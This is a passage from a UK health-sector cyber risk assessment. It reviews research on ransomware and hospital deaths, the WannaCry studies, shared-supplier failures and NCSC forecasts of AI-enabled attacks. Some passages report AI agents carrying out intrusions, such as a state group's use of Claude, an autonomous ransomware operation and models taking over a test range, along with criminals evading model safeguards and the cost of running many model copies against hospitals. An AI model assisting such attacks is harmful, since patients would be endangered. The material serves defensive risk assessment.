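The strongest evidence that ransomware increases deaths comes from the United States. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked a database of hospital ransomware attacks between 2016 and 2021 to claims from US Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. (It has no connection with the Australian scheme of the same name.)

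They could not simply compare patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients who had already left. The sickest people stay longest, so those in hospital on any given day are more likely to die than the average patient. The researchers therefore measured the same gap at hospitals that had not been attacked, and subtracted it:

effect of the attack = (*D* − *E*) at attacked hospitals − (*D* − *E*) at comparison hospitals

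Here *D* is the share of patients who died in hospital among those present when the attack began, and *E* is the share who died in hospital among those whose stay had ended in the previous five weeks. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works if the gap between *D* and *E* would have been the same at both groups of hospitals without an attack. This assumption is reasonable because hospitals cannot choose when criminals strike, and the researchers found nothing in a hospital's recent activity that predicted the timing of an attack.

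Neprash and colleagues found that the in-hospital death rate at attacked hospitals rose by 1.27 percentage points from an average of 3.74%, a 34% increase, relative to similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state. Relative to hospitals that were attacked later, it rose by 1.40 points from an average of 3.64%, a 38% increase. The results changed little when the researchers left out the two largest attacks.

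The range of 34% to 38% reflects only the choice of comparison group, and the statistical uncertainty is much larger. The standard errors in the paper's appendix give 95% confidence intervals of about 0.4 to 2.1 and 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with an increase of 11% or 60%. Quoting "34 to 38 percent" in an assessment without these intervals would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

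*Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier version of the study by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, covered 74 attacks and put the overall rise in the death rate at 21% to 36%. In the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, the death rate rose by 36% to 55%, as one would expect if disruption was the cause. Among Black patients the rise was 62% to 73%. The death rate was also 13% to 15% higher among patients who arrived during the first week of an attack, but hospitals were turning some people away by then, so the mix of patients may explain part of this.

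The main reason for caution is that McGlave and colleagues found no matching rise in deaths within 30 days. Perhaps the attacks hastened the deaths of people who would have died within weeks anyway, or delayed discharges so that some people died in hospital instead of at home. The 30-day estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a substantial increase, with a confidence interval from about 0.8 points lower to 1.2 points higher. Until someone measures this better, an assessor should describe the extra deaths as deaths in hospital and avoid estimating how many years of life patients lost to the attacks.

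Hospitals hit by ransomware treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The national death toll was small compared with other causes of death. Straw and colleagues report that the study estimated 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the whole period, or about one a month.

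### An illustration for one hospital

An assessor could use these results to estimate deaths from a single attack. If ransomware stopped the systems of a hypothetical hospital with 600 inpatients, 3% of whom would normally die before leaving, the expected number of deaths without the attack would be 18. A 34% rise in deaths would add about 6, and a 38% rise about 7.

| Method | Extra deaths among 600 inpatients |
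|---|---|
| Central estimates, 34% to 38% of 18 deaths | 6 or 7 |
| Ends of the confidence intervals, 11% to 63% of 18 deaths | 2 to 11 |
| Rise in percentage points, 1.27 to 1.40 per 100 patients | about 8 |

The 3% is an average for all admissions, close to the 3.1% mortality that Neprash and colleagues give for the attacked hospitals in 2019. An assessor who instead took the higher death rate of patients in bed on a particular day, and increased that by 34%, would overestimate the effect, because the researchers calculated their percentages from an average across the whole sample. The estimate leaves out patients who arrive after the attack, whose ambulances go elsewhere, or whose treatment the hospital postpones.

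The US figure may not apply to England. It comes from patients who were mostly over 65, while English hospitals also treat children, younger adults and women giving birth. Their normal death rates are much lower, and attacks may not raise them by the same percentage. The attacked hospitals were also larger than other American hospitals, less often rural, and more often major trauma centres (24% compared with 13%), according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* (McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues, 2023). Attacks seem to disrupt rural hospitals to a similar degree, according to *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024), but rural patients have further to travel for help.

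Differences between the health systems could make the figure higher or lower in England. NHS England can coordinate hospitals across a region more easily than competing American providers can, which should help patients reach a working hospital, but those hospitals may have few free beds. The type of disruption may also differ. The US attacks ranged from hardly any disruption to the loss of nearly everything, while the Synnovis attack removed one service from several organisations at once. The US result is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating a wide range for England, but a poor basis for a single national total.

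### Whether patients at neighbouring hospitals suffer

When a cyber attack forces a hospital to turn ambulances away, the patients go to other hospitals. Two studies examined the effects in San Diego, California, after ransomware hit four hospitals in May 2021. The four hospitals belonged to Scripps Health (Fierce Healthcare, *Scripps ransomware post-mortem reveals significant ripple effects for nearby hospitals*). They accounted for about a quarter of the region's inpatients, and the disruption lasted four weeks.

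*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,857 visits to two nearby emergency departments that were not attacked. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) studied 78 cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals. Both compared the four weeks of the attack with the four weeks before and the four weeks after.

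| At the two neighbouring hospitals | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Cardiac arrests that began outside hospital | 10 | 22 | 12 |
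| Of these, survived with good brain function | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The extra demand affected the neighbouring emergency departments. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, and the number of people who left before seeing a clinician more than doubled. But Dameff and colleagues found no delay for stroke patients, who had a brain scan a median of 18 minutes after arrival, compared with 19 before the attack. The departments seem to have protected their most urgent patients while others waited or left. The researchers did not measure deaths.

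The cardiac arrest result is more alarming but less certain. Among people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% in the month before the attack to under 5% during it, or one patient in 22. If one more of those 22 patients had had a good outcome, the difference from the previous month would not have been statistically significant on an exact test. But in the months before and after the attack combined, nine of 22 patients had good outcomes, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in a hundred.

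Pham and colleagues suggest that diverted ambulances took longer to get patients to advanced care, or that crowded hospitals treated patients less well. They lacked complete data on ambulance times and on whether bystanders attempted resuscitation, both of which strongly affect survival. The cause is therefore unproven, but the association is strong enough to plan for.

Evidence from other attacks confirms that patients go to other hospitals when one is attacked. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) examined eight disruptive attacks in California between 2014 and 2020, which affected 15 hospitals (counts from Gotkine, 2024, *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware*). Emergency visits fell for a time at the attacked hospitals and rose at those nearby.

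Neprash and colleagues, however, analysed almost two million admissions and found no significant rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. This is compatible with the cardiac arrest study because the two covered different patients. Neprash and colleagues looked at all Medicare patients already in neighbouring hospitals when an attack began, most of whom had a bed and a treatment plan before the extra ambulances came. Pham and colleagues looked at people in cardiac arrest who still had to reach a hospital, for whom a few minutes' delay can be fatal.

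The attacks also differed in severity. The national study averaged many incidents, some of which caused little disruption, whereas San Diego lost much of the use of a quarter of its hospital capacity for a month. The average effect nationally could be close to zero even if the worst attacks seriously harmed patients nearby.

A large sample could easily miss such an effect, as a rough calculation shows. If 40% of the 22 patients had survived to leave hospital, as in the month before, about nine would have survived instead of four. Those five extra deaths equal about 0.3% of the 1,722 patients admitted through those emergency departments during the attack. The national study estimated a rise of 0.13 percentage points for hospitals in the same region, with a confidence interval reaching about 0.4, so it could not rule out an effect as large as the one in San Diego.

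The earlier version of the national study also found no increase in deaths among patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals during the first week, so a large general effect on newly arrived patients is unlikely. An assessment could assume that neighbouring hospitals will be crowded after any serious attack, and include extra deaths from cardiac arrest only in scenarios where a region loses a large share of its emergency capacity.

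### Whether WannaCry caused deaths

Two studies of the NHS appear to disagree about whether WannaCry increased deaths in 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found no increase. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* (Zhang, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2023) found higher mortality at the trusts WannaCry affected.

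Ghafur and colleagues used national hospital records to compare the week of the WannaCry attack with other weeks between April and June. At the 34 infected trusts, total admissions fell by about 6%, planned admissions by 9% and emergency attendances by 6%. These trusts cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments because of the attack, and five of them diverted ambulances. The researchers valued the lost activity at £5.9 million. The government's estimate of the cost was much higher, but it also included the repair of computer systems.

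Ghafur and colleagues' evidence on deaths is much weaker. They counted only patients who died in an emergency department that week, so they missed deaths on the wards or after patients went home. An average trust had 0.3 emergency department deaths a day, and the confidence interval for the effect of infection ran from 0.1 fewer to 0.1 more. The study therefore could not rule out an increase of about a third, roughly the rise that Neprash and colleagues later found among American inpatients. Ghafur and colleagues also call mortality a crude measure of harm.

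Zhang and colleagues used a broader measure, an index that compares deaths in hospital or within 30 days of discharge with the number expected for each trust's patients. In 2017 the index was 7.28 points higher at trusts affected by WannaCry than at other trusts, after adjustment for staffing, bed occupancy and other differences. Chance is an unlikely explanation (confidence interval 3.43 to 11.14). But the study was about sharing patient records between family doctors and hospitals. It included WannaCry as one of the background factors in the calculation, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the attack caused the deaths.

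The size of the excess is a reason to doubt that the attack caused it. The index covers a whole year, and if 100 on the index means the expected number of deaths, as the size of the figures suggests, the affected trusts had about 7% more deaths that year than similar trusts. If a single week of disruption caused that excess, deaths that week would have been almost five times the normal number. Even if the effects lasted a month, deaths that month would have nearly doubled. Staff and coroners would surely have noticed either increase.

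A more likely explanation is that the affected trusts already had higher mortality. A trust that struggled to maintain its computers may also have had old buildings, too little money or weak management, and the adjustments may not have captured all of this. Comparing each trust's mortality before and after May 2017 would test that explanation. A monthly comparison of infected and uninfected trusts, including deaths after discharge, would also avoid the main weakness of the 2019 study.

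A researcher stopped WannaCry from spreading by activating its kill switch, on the evening of the first day according to Ghafur and colleagues, or after four days according to the Cabinet Office. Either way, hospitals could begin repairs much sooner than Synnovis, which needed more than two months to rebuild its core systems. The absence of a measurable rise in deaths in 2017 therefore gives little reassurance about a longer outage. But nobody has shown that WannaCry killed patients, and an assessment should not use the 2023 result to claim that it did.

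### Using this evidence for AI-assisted attacks

No evidence links frontier AI to any of the attacks behind these estimates. WannaCry spread in 2017, the American mortality data end in 2021, and Qilin attacked Synnovis in June 2024, when no model could yet complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level exercises.

A late blood result is equally dangerous whether the attacker wrote the malicious software, bought it or had a model produce it. An assessor can therefore use the evidence from Synnovis and the American hospitals to estimate the harm from an AI-assisted attack that stops the same services for the same length of time.

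The evidence cannot show how often such outages will happen or how severe they will be. The American average includes attacks that hardly disrupted care. That average will be too low if AI helps criminals reach more of a hospital's systems before anyone responds, or return while staff are still repairing the damage. The 36% to 55% rise seen during the more disruptive attacks would then be a better figure for a severe scenario, although it comes from the earlier version of the study.

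Past attacks also left most other hospitals working. Patients in San Diego could go to hospitals less than a mile away, and other London trusts could use organs that trusts in south-east London could not. If attackers disabled many hospitals at once, the harm could grow faster than the number of hospitals affected, because there would be fewer places to send patients.

If AI also leads to more attacks on general practices, pharmacies and care homes, assessors will have much less evidence about the resulting harm than they have for hospitals. Many patients of these services depend on repeat prescriptions or regular monitoring, and the harm to them may appear weeks later in the records of a hospital that was not attacked. To measure it, investigators would need to follow the patients of an attacked practice, including those who became ill at home.

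## When an attack on health care threatens national security

Official definitions of a national risk cover more than an attack that disables many hospitals at once. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* includes only risks with a substantial impact on the UK's safety, security or critical systems at a national level. Health care is also one of 13 sectors of critical national infrastructure, which Mondaq's *Healthcare, Resilience And Critical National Infrastructure* defines as systems whose loss could cause many deaths or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. But the designation covers the whole sector, including small suppliers, so it can't be used to tell which attacks matter nationally.

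An assessment could treat an attack on health care as a threat to national security if the attack overwhelms hospitals' ability to help one another, coincides with another crisis, serves a hostile state, or exposes data of intelligence value.

### From a local outage to a national threat

Hospitals in difficulty rely on mutual aid, in which others take their patients or lend them staff and supplies. In November 2024 a cyber incident affected three hospital trusts in Liverpool. NHS England's *Annual emergency preparedness, resilience and response (EPRR) assurance report* records that the North West region managed it at level 3, one below the level that requires national command. Even the Synnovis attack did not exceed what mutual aid could handle, and that aid saved donated organs from going to waste.

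Deaths give a rough idea of where those limits might lie. On the national risk scale, a "moderate" impact covers up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The American mortality research suggests six or seven extra deaths when a hospital with 600 inpatients loses its systems, so an attack on about 30 such hospitals would cause more than 200. Given the uncertainty in that research, the number of hospitals could range from 18 to 100. It may be towards the lower end, because more patients would probably die at each hospital if its neighbours could not help.

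A smaller attack could threaten national security if another crisis had already used up the spare capacity. Marsh's *Emergency Preparedness, Resilience and Response (EPRR) Annual Report and Assurance update* describes how the doctors' strike of December 2025 came when winter pressure had left the NHS at its most vulnerable. The NHS coped, but it would have had less capacity that week to cover for the loss of a laboratory. War would strain it more. London Loves Business' *NHS prepares for mass military casualties* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence and the NHS have held six joint wargames since 2025 on receiving large numbers of military casualties. A hostile state could time an attack to coincide with a strike or a war, so an assessor should not assume that an attack and another crisis would overlap only by chance.

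An intrusion that serves a hostile state can threaten national security before any patient notices it. For example, an intruder with access to the hospitals that would receive wounded soldiers could wait until the soldiers arrived before disrupting care. WannaCry showed that state involvement alone is not a reliable sign of such a threat, so assessors should also ask what the access would let a state do in a conflict.

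A diagnosis, an address or a family connection in stolen records could help a foreign intelligence service identify or blackmail an official. The number of records is a poor measure of this danger, because one minister's psychiatric notes could be more useful than a million appointment dates. In 2026 patient data from UK Biobank, a research database, appeared for sale on Chinese auction sites, according to Patient Safety Learning. The listings do not show that the Chinese state wanted or bought the data. An assessor would need to know whether a buyer could identify the people in the data, and whether any of them held sensitive posts.

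### Common-cause failure

The number of hospitals that fail together depends heavily on what they share. In a common-cause failure, a single event, such as the loss of a shared supplier, disables many organisations at once.

Suppose each of 200 hospitals has a 1% chance of an outage in any year, and the outages are independent. On average, two hospitals will have an outage each year. The chance that 20 or more will have one in the same year is about 3 in 100 trillion.

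If all 200 hospitals instead depend on one supplier, which has a 1% chance of failing each year and is the only cause of outages, the average is still two hospital outages a year. But all 200 hospitals now fail together, on average once in 100 years, and there are no outages in the other years.

The table adds a version with two independent suppliers, each serving 100 hospitals. The last row is based on the assumptions that mutual aid can cover ten hospitals at a time and, to be cautious, that all of a year's outages overlap.

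| | Independent hospitals | One shared supplier | Two suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outages a year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of a year with no outage | 13% | 99% | 98% |
| Chance of 20 or more in a year | About 3 in 100 trillion | 1% | 2% |
| Average outages a year that mutual aid cannot cover | Almost none | 1.9 | 1.8 |

An assessor who compared only the averages would rate the three arrangements as equally safe. Past incidents would be no better a guide, because there is an 82% chance that 20 years of records would show no failure of the single supplier.

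Adding a second supplier would reduce the loss of all 200 hospitals to about once in 10,000 years, but the loss of 100, still far more than mutual aid can cover, would happen about once in 50 years. Giving half the hospitals a fallback that works without the single supplier would help more, cutting the hospital outages that mutual aid cannot cover from 1.9 a year to 0.9.

A common-cause failure occurred without any attack in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than eight million Windows computers worldwide. In England it disrupted both EMIS Web, a record system for general practices, and Lorenzo, a record system for hospitals, according to Skills for Health's *When the lights go out… how ready is your workforce?*. *NHS IT outages disrupt 274,620 patient interactions* (Tarre, 2026) puts the number of patient interactions disrupted at 12,528, based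 on freedom of information responses from NHS England and five large trusts. A list of products would have shown EMIS Web and Lorenzo as separate systems, but not that one event could stop both.

### Which shared services to map

A national map should start with laboratories and patient record systems, because both have already failed across many organisations. It should also include the blood supply. NHSBT, the national blood service, scores the risk of losing its critical IT at 20 out of 25 in its *Board Assurance Framework* (2026), mainly because of cyber security. The map should also cover telephone services. Marsh lists a national outage of the 111 medical advice line in June 2025 and a failure of 999 telephony at an ambulance service a month later. The NHS has also had to manage the effects of a cyber attack on Stryker, which makes medical equipment.

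Other dependencies are easier to overlook because clinicians never use them directly. These include data centres, login services, power, water, telecommunications and security software. The national monitoring that Gill described relies on a single Microsoft security product. The 2024 outage began with a fault in security software, and a similar fault in this product could affect hospitals throughout England.

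For each service, the map should record who depends on it, how long each organisation can treat patients safely without it, and what the fallback depends on. For example, two laboratories may have agreed to cover for each other, but if the same company hosts both their systems, neither can help the other when that company fails.

### How the government ranks the risk

According to Marsh and Lester, NHS England ranks a cyber incident above a pandemic in both likelihood and impact, partly because it already has pandemic preparations in place. After the board asked in March 2026 why only the cyber risk was on the strategic register, NHS England moved pandemic preparedness up to the operational register, one level below.

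The target of 16 for 2030 is modest. A score of 16 requires a likelihood of four and an impact of four, so NHS England aims to reduce each by one point. Marsh and Lester accept that this would still exceed the board's risk appetite, the level of risk it is willing to tolerate. They blame the persistent threat, uneven standards across the service, and the time and money needed for supplier checks and recovery planning. The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects attackers to have open models comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra about three years before the 2030 deadline.

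The National Risk Register of July 2026 ranks a pandemic above cyber attacks on infrastructure. It rates the impact of a pandemic as catastrophic and that of cyber attacks as moderate, and gives both a likelihood of 5–25%. But the pandemic figure covers five years and the cyber figure two, so the annual likelihood is roughly 1–6% for a pandemic and 3–13% for cyber attacks. The cyber event is therefore more likely in both registers, but their impact ratings differ.

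Both ratings are for a "reasonable worst case", which excludes highly unlikely extremes. Officials score its effects on seven aspects of national life, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and outside experts challenge the result. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) explains that the scenario is not a prediction of what is most likely to happen. The likelihood score covers only that scenario, so it excludes the many smaller attacks that hospitals will suffer.

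The method gives planners something definite to prepare for, and because the national register uses one scale, they can compare a flood with a cyber attack. Its weakness is that the result depends on which scenarios are excluded as too extreme. The shared supplier in the example has a 2% chance of failing within two years, which would score 3 out of 5 for likelihood, so "every hospital at once" is not necessarily too extreme to include.

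The rating for cyber attacks also does not show the risk to the health service separately. The Cabinet Office explained in the 2023 edition that the position on the matrix combined several infrastructure scenarios, and the 2026 matrix still has a single entry under the same number. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a health scenario would be well above "moderate".

The 2023 health scenario needs updating in other ways too. It was based on WannaCry, with a warning that an attack aimed at the NHS would be more severe if the attacker wanted to cause disruption. In the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, the attackers handed over the decryption keys for free but still demanded money not to publish its data. According to Marsh, NHS England now tells trusts to prepare for cyber outages of up to six months. A scenario for frontier AI should cover an outage at least that long.

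### The July 2026 exercise

NHS England planned an exercise for July 2026 that could have tested the limits of mutual aid. Its board had seen the value of a rehearsal for Exercise Pegasus, the government's pandemic simulation. HTN's *Digital delivery operating model and national systems in focus* (2025) reports that the board recommended a top-tier cyber equivalent involving ministers and outside partners. By March 2026, Bailie was reporting slow progress. His committee wanted the exercise to focus on how the service would operate and make decisions, rather than on how engineers would restore its computers.

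That was a sensible choice, because during a long outage somebody has to decide which hospitals close to ambulances and who gets the remaining laboratory capacity. The June plan kept this emphasis but involved only a small sample of organisations. Such a sample can test whether decisions reach the right people, but not whether neighbouring hospitals would have enough beds if the whole country needed them.

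As of early December 2026, NHS England does not appear to have published any results or confirmed that the exercise took place. In the United States, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, ran a national exercise this year. In its *Operation Vital Signs Recap* (2026), the council promised a public report for review in November.

The British government plans to hold its largest home defence exercise in decades in 2027. Ministers and hundreds of officials will respond to a mix of threats such as cyber attacks, sabotage and disinformation, according to The Straits Times' *Britain to test readiness for hybrid attack* (2026). The scenario is secret, but if it included a long hospital outage, it would test two of the conditions together: a hostile state and a simultaneous crisis.

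### Whether AI is a national security threat

In April 2026 Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that AI was not yet a national security threat because the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities", as Clarke reports in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*. But in the same remarks he called models like Mythos "warning shots" and wanted organisations to improve their defences with ten times the urgency.

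Evidence from real attacks supports his premise. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), the NCSC's annual review found that none of the AI use it had observed in attacks enabled a new class of attack. His argument also usefully places responsibility with the boards that own the systems, which can fix familiar weaknesses with known remedies. If ministers described AI as a wholly new danger, a trust might come to see its unpatched servers as the intelligence agencies' responsibility.

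An attack can do national damage without using a new technique. WannaCry exploited a flaw that already had a patch, and it disrupted a third of NHS trusts in England. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) warned of a cascading crisis in which coordinated or interconnected attacks spread rapidly, and those attacks would not need new techniques either.

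More attacks would not necessarily cross the threshold, however. If AI raised each independent hospital's yearly chance of an outage from 1% to 10%, there would be 20 outages in an average year. If each lasted three weeks, only about one hospital would be down at a time, on average, and the others could probably cover for it through mutual aid.

The danger is greater if AI lets one attacker hit many hospitals at the same time. A team of human specialists can work on only a few networks at once, so hospitals that share an unpatched flaw would tend to fall one after another, giving the rest time to react. With enough copies of a capable model, the team could try them all in one night, and the shared flaw could make many fail together. At $168 each, the median cost of a successful run in the Zero Energy test, 200 attempts would cost about $34,000. Real hospitals would differ from that simulated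 network, and many attempts might fail, but a few dozen successes would be enough to threaten national security.

Since April, officials have put more emphasis on scale. In a June lecture, Horne warned that Britain was already fighting the opening exchanges of future conflicts in cyberspace (The Record, *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure*, 2026). He also gave the NCSC's assessment that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure (RUSI). In November he repeated that AI had not invented new ways to attack, but said that people could now exploit long-tolerated flaws "at a scale and pace that was once unimaginable" (Professional Security, *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*, 2026). The NCSC also expects AI-powered malware to feature in a ransomware attack on British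 critical infrastructure by 2028 (techUK, *NCSC Annual Review*).

Horne does not appear to have withdrawn his April statement, and he still holds its premise. But his agency now forecasts attacks on critical infrastructure that use old flaws, so it is hard to argue that AI stays below the threshold because it relies on old flaws. The Zero Energy test, in which models built their own tools, also weakens the premise.

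## How to state the likelihood and AI's share of it

When the NCSC calls an attack "highly likely", it means the chance is about 80% to 90%. British intelligence analysts use a shared scale, the probability yardstick, that ties such phrases to ranges of probability. The office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for these analysts, published the current version in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

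| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts express likelihood in phrases because they seldom have the data to support a figure as precise as 55%. They are also supposed to avoid sentences like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because "might" implies a judgement without making one. A health assessment that said only that AI "could" disrupt hospitals would have the same fault.

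The yardstick is finer than the likelihood scores in the national risk register. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) gives the top score, 5, to any event with a chance above 25%. An event that analysts call "unlikely" can therefore get the same score as one they call "almost certain". A health assessment that uses scores should print the probability beside each one.

### Likelihood and confidence

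Likelihood is the chance that something will happen. Confidence is how good the basis for that estimate is. According to PHIA, analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is.

Suppose an assessor judges it likely, meaning a 55% to 75% chance, that an ordinary technical fault will stop a hospital laboratory next year, and also likely that an AI agent will break into a hospital network. The judgement about faults might come from ten years of outage records, and the one about AI from a few tests on simulated networks. A single new test could change the AI estimate a lot, so the assessor should have high confidence in the estimate for faults and low confidence in the one for AI.

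Readers can easily mistake low confidence for low likelihood. According to research by the National Intelligence University, an American government college, senior officials' questions showed confusion when analysts put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. Putting them in separate sentences would help. The sentence on confidence should also give the reason for the rating and, where possible, what would raise it, such as a test on a simulated hospital with a security team defending it.

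### The NCSC's three assessments

The NCSC has published three assessments of how AI affects cyber attacks: *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (November 2026). The third came out with the annual review. The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) reports the review's main forecasts.

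| | January 2024 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Two years | 2027 | 2028 |
| General effect | Almost certainly more attacks, with greater impact | Almost certainly more frequent and intense threats | AI almost certainly a "force multiplier" |
| Advanced attacks and states | Sophisticated uses highly likely to be limited to well-resourced attackers | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely | States highly likely to use AI routinely |
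| Criminals | AI likely to contribute to the ransomware threat | Criminal use of AI highly likely to increase | AI-powered malware highly likely in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure |

The strongest phrase, "almost certain", appears mostly in broad statements that would be hard to prove wrong. The November forecasts are more useful because they describe events that someone could check for.

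The NCSC also changed its caveats. In January 2024 it assumed no major AI breakthrough and said this assumption needed to be kept under review. In May 2025 it warned that "technical surprise is likely". Neither document gives a confidence rating for its judgements. Tech Monitor quotes Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the May 2025 report, as calling it a declassified intelligence assessment. The public cannot see the intelligence behind such a report, so a confidence rating would be especially useful to them.

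### How the earlier forecasts turned out

The NCSC's January 2024 forecast that AI would increase the number and impact of attacks is difficult to check. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that nationally significant incidents more than doubled in a year and that the most serious category grew by half, to 18. Officials attributed the surge to ransomware and the country's growing dependence on digital systems. The NCSC was right about the direction, but these figures cannot show that AI caused the increase.

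Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, thought even that forecast went too far. In TechFinitive's *UK law enforcement agency issues warning about AI-aided ransomware*, he argued that criminals had used AI for years and that language models could write phishing emails and primitive malware but could not do all the basic work of an attack. This was a fair description of early 2024 models. Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, took a middle position. Tech Monitor reports that she called AI's use in attacks "evolutionary, not revolutionary" in the near term.

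The NCSC's estimates for particular stages of an attack went out of date sooner. It expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help in moving through a network, and novices none. In November 2025, within the two years the forecast covered, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model for 80% to 90% of the work in a spying campaign, including moving through networks. People still made a few of the main decisions.

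The May 2025 assessment predicted criminals' behaviour well. The NCSC thought they would probably try to get round the safeguards on AI models and adapt commercial tools meant for penetration testers. By autumn 2026 it was describing criminals who did both. It also expected AI to shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and its exploitation. The available measures show that this time has fallen, but they differ on how much.

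The NCSC's forecast that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 is now more doubtful. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Jadepuffer* describes a ransomware operation in which an AI agent found login details, moved through a network and encrypted data without continuous human direction. But the agent used well-known methods, so the attack may not count as advanced. The models that took over AISI's Zero Energy range did more original work, but only in a simulation. The forecast refers to the "development" of such attacks, and the NCSC did not explain whether a successful test would count.

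Even a clear case before the end of 2027 would not prove that the NCSC had judged badly. If analysts use "unlikely" correctly, about three in ten of the events they call unlikely should happen. Checking whether they use it correctly would take dozens of forecasts, each precise enough for a reader to tell whether it came true. A health service could start building a record of such forecasts with its first assessment.

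### What would count as an AI-powered ransomware attack

Under PHIA (2025)'s common standards, it should be possible to prove a judgement wrong, and the judgement should contain a hypothesis, a phrase from the probability yardstick and a timeframe. The NCSC's forecast of AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure has all three, but its hypothesis and timeframe are open to interpretation.

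"By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, which is either 14 or 26 months after the forecast's publication on 3 November 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives the deadline as "before 2028", while The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* uses a two-year period, which ends during 2028.

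"AI-powered malware" is harder to define. It might mean malicious software that an AI model wrote, software that queries a model while it runs, or ordinary software that an AI agent operates. It is also unclear whether a failed attack counts. The hypothetical cases below show that whether an incident counts depends heavily on these choices and has little to do with the effect on patients.

| Hypothetical event | Would the forecast have come true? | Effect on patients |
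|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI-written ransomware to lock a food distributor's office computers | Yes | None directly |
| A hospital detects AI-written ransomware and isolates it within an hour | Probably, if failed attacks count | Little or none |
| An AI agent breaks into a hospital and runs ransomware that a person wrote | Depends on the definition | Possibly severe |
| Criminals without AI stop a regional laboratory for two months | No | Severe |

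The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions does not settle the matter either. Government is critical infrastructure, and Burnham called the attack AI-enabled, but officials have not said it involved ransomware.

Some of the disagreement about timing may come from these definitions. Anthony Young, chief executive of the security company Bridewell, told Infosecurity Magazine that the two-year warning "feels generous" because AI is already helping attackers. That is true of AI-assisted attacks in general, but the NCSC's forecast is narrower. Bridewell also sells protection to infrastructure operators, so it benefits from a sense of urgency.

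The forecast covers all critical infrastructure, so the chance for health care alone must be lower. If each of the 13 sectors had the same chance *p* of such an attack, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)^13

For this to be between 80% and 90%, *p* must be between about 12% and 16%. On these assumptions, an attack on health care is "highly unlikely" even though an attack somewhere in the country's infrastructure is "highly likely". The real chance for health care is probably higher, since ransomware groups find hospitals attractive, but nobody can calculate it from the national forecast.

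The July 2026 risk register gives cyber attacks on infrastructure a likelihood of only 5% to 25% over two years. That figure is for a reasonable worst case, so it does not necessarily contradict the NCSC's forecast, which a minor ransomware incident could fulfil. A health assessment needs to estimate the likelihood of events between these two extremes, such as the loss of a laboratory for a week.

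A forecast for health care might read: "It is likely (55% to 75%) that between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028 a cyber attack will stop laboratory testing at an English NHS trust for more than 48 hours, and that investigators will find direct evidence that an AI agent carried out part of the attack." The probability is only an example. The assessment should also name the body that will decide whether the event happened.

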